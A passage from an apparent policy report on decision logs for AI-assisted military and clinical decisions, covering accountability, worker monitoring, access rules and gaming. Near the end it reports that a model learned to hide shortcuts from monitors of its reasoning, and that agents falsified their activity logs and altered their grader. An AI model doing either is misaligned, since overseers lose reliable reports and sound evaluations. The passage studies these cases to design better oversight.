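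Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, cite further harmful effects of accountability: people can become more averse to risk, more committed to a failing course and more easily distracted by irrelevant details. For example, an operator who expects questions about every page the log shows she didn't open may open them all, and give some weight to information that has no bearing on the case.

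Recording also takes time and attention. Tetlock and Mellers mention the worry that analysts will spend effort on convincing their superiors of their rigour instead of on understanding the world. When Operator B approved the attack, she had 21 seconds left. If the software had required a 30-second explanation before accepting a rejection or a request for a visual check, the drone would have reached the base before she finished. Asking for the explanation later avoids this delay, but people are then more likely to defend what they did.

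### Asking for reasons evenly

An organisation can remove most of the extra burden on overrides by asking about acceptances too. The table compares four ways to do this for the operator with 200 decisions and 20 overrides.

| When the log asks for a reason | Reasons per shift | Time per shift | Average extra cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every override | 20 | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Every decision | 200 | 100 minutes | None |
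| Every override and 10% of acceptances | 38 | 19 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 10% of all decisions, chosen at random | 20 | 10 minutes | None |

The existing rule requires operators to give a reason for every override. Also requiring reasons for a sample of acceptances nearly doubles the work and barely reduces the extra effort of overriding compared with accepting. However, it lets reviewers compare the reasons for accepting with the reasons for overriding, and operators can no longer assume that agreement will go unquestioned. Sampling acceptances and overrides at the same rate removes the difference in effort and takes no more time than the existing rule, but it loses information, since only about two of the 20 overrides will come with a reason.

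Operators should therefore still be able to volunteer a reason. The log can also include questions about serious warnings, such as a warning about old data, provided that operators get the same question whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

The timing of the question also involves a trade-off. If the software warns the operator before a decision that she will have to explain it, this meets Lerner and Tetlock's first condition, but she may take care only over the cases it announces. If it asks afterwards, every case is equally likely to be the one she has to explain, but her answer will be more of a defence of what she decided. Nobody seems to have compared the two for AI advice, so an organisation might reasonably try both.

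The wording of a prompt may also matter. Patil and colleagues note that changing one or two words can turn a polite request into a demand, or curiosity into an accusation. "What did you see that the system may have missed?" is probably better than "Justify your override", and the change is easy to make. Researchers have not fully investigated such signals, so their effect on decisions is uncertain.

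### Recording a judgment before the advice

Asking for the operator's own answer before showing the AI's can measure automation bias, but it can also change her decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online, who used AI advice to replace ingredients in meals. One version made participants decide before they saw the advice, and two others made them wait for it or request it. Taken together, these three versions led participants to accept wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced this most, which suggests that staff might resist them.

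Evidence from specialists is less favourable. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Tetlock and colleagues found something similar in people who had already taken a position. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task, so the main drawback was that radiologists rejected more good advice.

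Whether recording a radiologist's first answer is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong about ten of 200 scans, and recording a first answer makes radiologists reject 2% of its correct advice. They will then reject good advice on about four scans, so they must catch at least four more of the ten errors to make up for it, if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If the AI is wrong about 40 scans instead, they will reject good advice on about three scans and have many more errors to catch.

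A hospital can make clinicians less attached to their first answers by labelling those answers provisional and not counting changes of mind against anyone. If managers can see how often a radiologist abandons her first answer, she has a reason to stick to it. Sánchez proposes a sensible ideal, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one item of evidence and verify any disagreement, but no trial has shown that this works.

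### Reviewing decisions that turned out well

If people open the log only after disasters, operators will rightly expect to be held accountable for outcomes, whatever the policy. Reviewers can counter this by also examining a random sample of ordinary decisions, provided the outcomes are withheld from them, as in an inquiry. Operators then know that they can earn approval for a careful decision or criticism for a careless one, whatever the outcome.

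The experiments that Patil and colleagues describe support this in principle, but they did not test it with AI advice in a working organisation. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of five decisions per operator per month, a team of 20 operators needs 25 hours of review a month. The reviewers should be experienced colleagues whom the operators respect, and they should not publish a checklist so precise that following it becomes the whole task.

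Tetlock and Mellers warn that reviews of process can become a bureaucratic ritual, and suggest that some attention to accuracy can counter this. The team could compare reviewers' scores with later outcomes once a year. If the operators with the best scores make as many errors as everyone else, the reviewers are probably rewarding good paperwork. Reviewing operators' process will not help if they had no way to check the advice. Gaube and colleagues call this situation the illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

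Most of these remedies lack field evidence, so an organisation should test them on its own staff. It could require operators to give reasons for every override on half of its shifts and for a random 10% of decisions on the other half, and plant the same number of known errors in each half. It would need about 170 planted errors in each half, or roughly nine per operator in a team of 20, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 65%. It should also count how often operators reject correct advice.

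## Who may see the record, and how gaming is limited

A log that lets investigators trace a bad approval also lets a manager rank operators by speed, discipline the slowest and check who was away from their console at a given time. Operators know this, and it affects both their working lives and what they record. Somebody therefore has to decide who may read which parts of the log, and for what purpose.

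### What monitoring does to workers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with a total of 17,512 people. Monitored people reported more stress than unmonitored ones (a correlation of 0.19), which means that a typical monitored worker was more stressed than roughly 65% of unmonitored workers. Performance hardly differed (a correlation of 0.05, with a margin of error that included zero), although monitored people did slightly better on their core tasks (0.11).

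The kind of monitoring mattered more for performance than for stress. Monitoring for safety or administrative purposes was associated with better task performance (about 0.2), while monitoring with no stated purpose had no clear effect. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (−0.22, from only six samples), and workers had better attitudes when their employer was open about the monitoring (0.24). Stress was higher under every purpose tested, but no study had measured stress when the purpose was to help workers improve.

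*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a later meta-analysis, is less favourable to employers. It reports correlations between monitoring and stress (0.11), job satisfaction (−0.10) and performance (−0.01). Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting resources or deliberately working less, was slightly more common among monitored workers (0.09). Performance targets and feedback may worsen the effects on stress and satisfaction. The two meta-analyses draw on much the same research, so neither independently confirms the other.

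Involving workers in decisions may do little to reduce the stress associated with monitoring. Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations. Those under more monitoring reported more stress, and neither a supportive purpose nor a say in decisions measurably reduced it. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, found better performance among more heavily monitored employees in China, whether the monitoring aimed to develop them or to prevent misconduct. Both studies relied on surveys, which cannot easily show cause and effect.

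Few of these workers did work similar to approving an AI's recommendations, and a log that people open only after an error may bother them less than a daily score. Still, a designer should expect some extra stress and no general gain in performance, so a log has to be justified by its value as evidence. That is also a reason to keep it narrow. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) recommends collecting only what an organisation needs to address risks it can document. Investigators need to know that nine seconds passed between Operator B's alert and her approval, but not when she took breaks.

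### Four ways to restrict the use of a record

Aviation, the US military and hospitals have all tried to keep records available for learning while limiting their use for blame.

| Arrangement | Who gains access | When protection ends | What injured people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit recordings under international aviation rules | Accident investigators, and others if a designated authority agrees | Not even when the final report appears | The sound itself, and often its use in court |
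| US military safety investigations | Safety staff and commanders; a separate legal report is for everyone else | No fixed date | What witnesses told safety investigators in confidence |
| US patient-safety privilege | The hospital and the safety organisation it reports to | No fixed date, with an exception for some criminal cases | The hospital's own analysis of the error |
| Operating-room recorders | A few trained staff | The hospital usually deletes the recording within 30 days | The recording |

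The aviation rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains that cockpit recordings are protected from the moment of the accident, whoever holds them. Anyone who wants one for a court case must satisfy the authority that a material fact cannot be settled without it. The authority then weighs the benefit of disclosure against the harm to this and future investigations. Investigators may quote from a transcript in their report, but the public is never allowed to hear the audio. The manual mentions next of kin among the people who might ask to listen.

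Most other records are protected only while the investigators hold them. A litigant must pass the same test to get the investigators' copy of an air traffic control tape, but can ask air traffic control for the original. This division is sensible because it protects the investigators' work while keeping the underlying facts available.

National law has to put these rules into effect, and often it doesn't. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) gives a worldwide implementation rate of 49% for laws against disclosing cockpit recordings. *Protection of all cockpit recordings*, by the pilots' federation IFALPA, points out that Annex 13 doesn't define such recordings, so each country decides which ones to protect. IFALPA wants the rule to cover anything recorded in a cockpit. An air force or hospital that promises to protect "the decision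 log" would face the same dispute over whether screenshots and chat messages are protected, unless it listed them.

The US military often runs two investigations of the same crash. In 1973 an engine failed on an Air Force F-106B, and the pilot, Richard Hoover, was badly injured when he ejected. A legal investigation took sworn testimony and preserved evidence for lawsuits. A separate investigation, meant only to improve safety, took unsworn statements from witnesses who had been promised confidentiality. Hoover sued the makers of the ejection equipment, and they asked for both sets of statements. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the confidential statements. The makers still received the whole legal investigation and the factual parts of the safety investigation.

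Running two investigations costs more, and witnesses have to tell their story twice. This approach also works best for accidents such as crashes. A mistaken air strike might not count as an accident under the safety rules, and then the officer who dismissed a warning would be unable to explain why in confidence.

In American hospitals, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, which collects reports of errors from many hospitals. The Act doesn't protect patients' medical records. State laws also protect internal reviews, but courts limit that protection. In a 2026 order published by New York Courts, a judge in a lawsuit over a patient's death accepted that formal peer review was privileged. The judge held that the privilege did not cover what a witness personally knew about the patient's care, and gave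 the defendants 30 days to produce the audit trails.

### Recorders in operating theatres

An operating-room recorder stores video, sound and patient data during surgery. SickKids, a Canadian children's hospital, has recorders in three of its operating rooms, according to its *Operating Room Data Recorder (ORDR)*. Software blurs every figure and distorts the voices, and the hospital irreversibly erases the raw data after 30 days. Staff pause the recorder if a patient or family objects. If a family asks to see the footage, the hospital will refuse under an exemption in Ontario's health privacy law. The family can appeal to the privacy commissioner, but the footage may be erased before the commissioner decides unless the hospital suspends deletion.

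Stanford Medicine (2022) also deletes its recordings after 30 days and says the purpose is not to cast blame. Relias Media reports that St. Michael's, a Canadian hospital, analysed each operation within 48 hours and then destroyed the video and audio.

Surgeons have reason to want limits on who may see the record. Patient Safety Solutions summarises a study of 132 routine keyhole operations in which a recorder captured a median of 20 errors per operation. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year could therefore accumulate about 4,000 recorded errors in that time, and a hostile lawyer or manager could use a single bad-looking one against them.

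These promises are weaker than they sound, however. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation notes that before deletion, administrators can see the room number, the time and the patient's record number, so anyone who also has the staff rota could work out who the blurred surgeon is. A hospital also can't promise what a court will do. In Relias Media's *Black boxes are similar to birth videos and other taped recordings*, a health lawyer says plaintiffs can sometimes obtain surgical videos, depending on the hospital's own policies. Although hospitals typically overwrite surveillance video after 30 to 60 days, *Surveillance Video Can Make or Break Med Mal Defense* warns them never to delete footage out of fear of what it shows.

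### Whether protection shields institutions

Critics say that these rules mainly protect the organisations that write them. Sorry Works!'s *OR black boxes coming but stupid secrecy persists* attacks the practice of anonymising surgical recordings so that injured patients' lawyers can't use them. The hospital makes the recording, holds the only copy and decides when to delete it, while the injured patient is told that others will benefit from the lesson. Secrecy doesn't guarantee that anyone learns the lesson either. Centcom, for example, kept its findings on the Minab school strike to a handful of officers.

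People who want records protected from prosecutors and lawyers usually argue that without protection, people will stop admitting mistakes and more people will get hurt. Davis, a surgeon, makes this argument after a case in which the police easily obtained a recording. Davis also fears that staff who feel watched will respond less freely in an emergency. Supporters of protection don't generally ask for immunity. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that aviation would not get absolute protection, "nor should we", and accepted that the justice system has a role in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

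The reply is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the admissions people didn't make. It is much stronger for some records than for others. A pilot's confidential statement exists only because someone promised to protect it, and the injured person can usually establish the facts by other means. A surgical video would exist whether or not the surgeon felt safe, and nothing can replace it once the hospital deletes it.

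Most of a decision log, like a video, is recorded automatically. The software captures the recommendation, the screen, the times and the operator's action without relying on anyone's candour, so there is little reason to withhold these records from an injured person. There is a good case for keeping confidential the interviews and comments that operators volunteer for learning, because these depend on candour.

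### How people game the log

Restricting access removes some of the motive for gaming but not all of it. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) argues that how far surveillance strips workers' data of context is a key influence on whether they comply with it, alter it or resist it. An operator whose manager sees only "40 seconds, above average" has a reason to make the number look better.

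| Form of gaming | How it shows | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases as reasons | The same sentence under cases with little in common | Ask about fewer cases, with a question about the particular case | Fewer reasons to analyse |
| Waiting out a timer | Approvals bunch just after the button unlocks, with no page opened | Require a specific check instead of a delay | Wasted time when the check is pointless |
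| Approval under a shared login | One account active on two consoles, or for 20 hours | A badge tap for every approval | At two seconds each, 17 minutes per 500 decisions |
| Decision moved to phone or private chat | A hard case approved seconds after someone opens it | A logged channel as quick as the phone, and a field for who was consulted | More surveillance of conversations |
| AI used with its history switched off | Traffic to a chatbot, but no saved exchange in the file | An approved tool that always saves work on a case | Staff may avoid naive questions or use their own phones |
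| Over-classification | The share of secret entries jumps after a complaint | A written reason, an expiry date and outside spot checks | Time from scarce reviewers with security clearance |

None of these signs proves gaming. "Artefact from movement" may be the true reason for rejecting 30 different marks on 30 scans, so a reviewer has to check some of the scans. Doctors who dismiss drug alerts also enter stock reasons, often because the alert didn't warrant a more specific one.

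Timers are easier to test. Suppose the approve button unlocks after five seconds and 300 of 500 approvals arrive within the next half second. The organisation can lengthen the delay to eight seconds for a week. If the cluster moves to just after eight seconds, operators are probably waiting for the button rather than finishing a review. If the approvals are spread out instead, the delay isn't setting their pace.

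Private chats are the hardest to detect because the evidence is outside the system. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed planned air strikes in Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to delete themselves. The public found out because one of the officials had added a journalist by mistake. A ban alone won't stop private chats if the official channel is slow, since people under time pressure will use a faster one. Recording every call would capture more, but it would also discourage junior officers from calling colleagues to say they're unsure.

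People also switch off a chatbot's history to protect confidential data, so the organisation should provide a tool that is safe for such data before it punishes anyone. The organisation needs its own rule on saving exchanges, because the National Archives treats a general audit trail as a record only once someone puts it to official use.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that classification should cover the content of a decision record but never its existence. Parliament could then see, for example, that a unit made 412 decisions and classified the records of 380, and ask why. During a small operation, even the number of decisions could help an enemy, so an armed force might delay publishing it by six months.

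Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect people to game any published measure, and want an outside supervisor to keep the raw logs and audit a sample of decisions. Even a small sample works well against repeated gaming. If an operator games 40 entries a month and a reviewer examines a random 5% of all entries, the reviewer has an 87% chance of seeing at least one gamed entry each month. The same audit would probably miss a single entry falsified after a disaster, so the log also has to be tamper-evident.

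### Models adapt too

AI systems can also learn to leave things out of the record. Ezell and colleagues warned that penalising models for writing down plans to cheat can teach them to hide the plans, and Google has since reported a similar case. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed much of the remaining problem. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

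A model with access to its own log may also change it. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the system monitoring an agent should write the record, never the agent itself. They cite a case from July 2026 in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their activity logs and altered the program that graded them.

The comparison between the model and people is useful up to a point. If a hospital disciplines radiologists whenever they write "I did not open the earlier scan", they will soon stop writing it, and the hospital won't know whether they now open the scan. In both cases, the organisation should use the automatic record to find shortcuts and avoid punishing admissions of them. But training changed the model directly, and the result doesn't show that it feared anything or meant to deceive. People can understand a promise of protection, decide whether they trust it, and tell the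 truth even when doing so harms them. A hospital also can't let every admission go unpunished, because a radiologist might confess to signing reports while drunk.

### An access rule in three tiers

An organisation could write its rule along these lines.

| Tier | Who reads | What they see | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine learning | Experienced colleagues outside the operator's chain of command | A random sample, with codes for names and no outcomes; managers get totals for groups of ten or more | Training and changes to the system, never pay, ranking or discipline |
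| Serious incident | Independent investigators; the injured person or family receives a factual timeline | The full log for the relevant period, with names, settings and earlier warnings | Finding causes, warning other users and preparing a published summary |
| Court or parliament | Judge and parties, or a committee with security clearance | The factual log under ordinary disclosure rules; confidential interviews only if a material fact can't be settled without them | Liability, prosecution and oversight of the organisation |

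The manager whose department made the error should not decide whether a case moves from the first tier to the second. A death, a serious injury or a credible outside complaint should open the second tier automatically and stop all deletion. First-tier reviewers who find signs of wilful misconduct should take them to a small panel, which can open the second tier for that case alone. In the air-defence example, the owner of the survey drone would learn what the system recommended, how old the register was and when the operator approved the attack. She would not receive the radar's settings or the operator's confidential interview.

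The log should also record who reads it. If a supervisor opens one operator's entries 40 times in a month and nobody else's, the system should notify both the operator and an independent reviewer. The rule needs a penalty to be credible, and the simplest is to bar the organisation from using improperly accessed evidence to discipline anyone. This will sometimes protect a careless operator, but a court could still obtain the evidence through the third tier.

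People who record dissent need extra protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to read the full record while the public sees a summary that leaves out the names of those who challenged the decision, so that junior staff can object without being penalised. The summary would still name anyone who overrode a warning. For a military decision, it would be safer to publish the person's office and give the name only to investigators and courts, because a named officer could become a target.

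They also warn that organisations may log dissent after the decision, to make it look as if somebody listened to an objection that never had a chance to change anything. The software should therefore timestamp each objection on entry and give the objector a receipt with the entry's fingerprint. If the entry later disappears, the objector can prove that it existed without taking any secret material home. Such a receipt could have helped the Air Force lawyer who objected to the strike at Baghuz.

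In a crew of four, everyone will know who objected, even if the log uses codes instead of names. The organisation must therefore protect the objector from retaliation as well as exposure. If it dismisses her, moves her or passes her over for promotion within two years of a recorded objection, it should have to show an outside body that it had another reason. This protection should also cover honest objections that turn out to be wrong, because people who are punished for mistaken warnings will hesitate to give correct ones.
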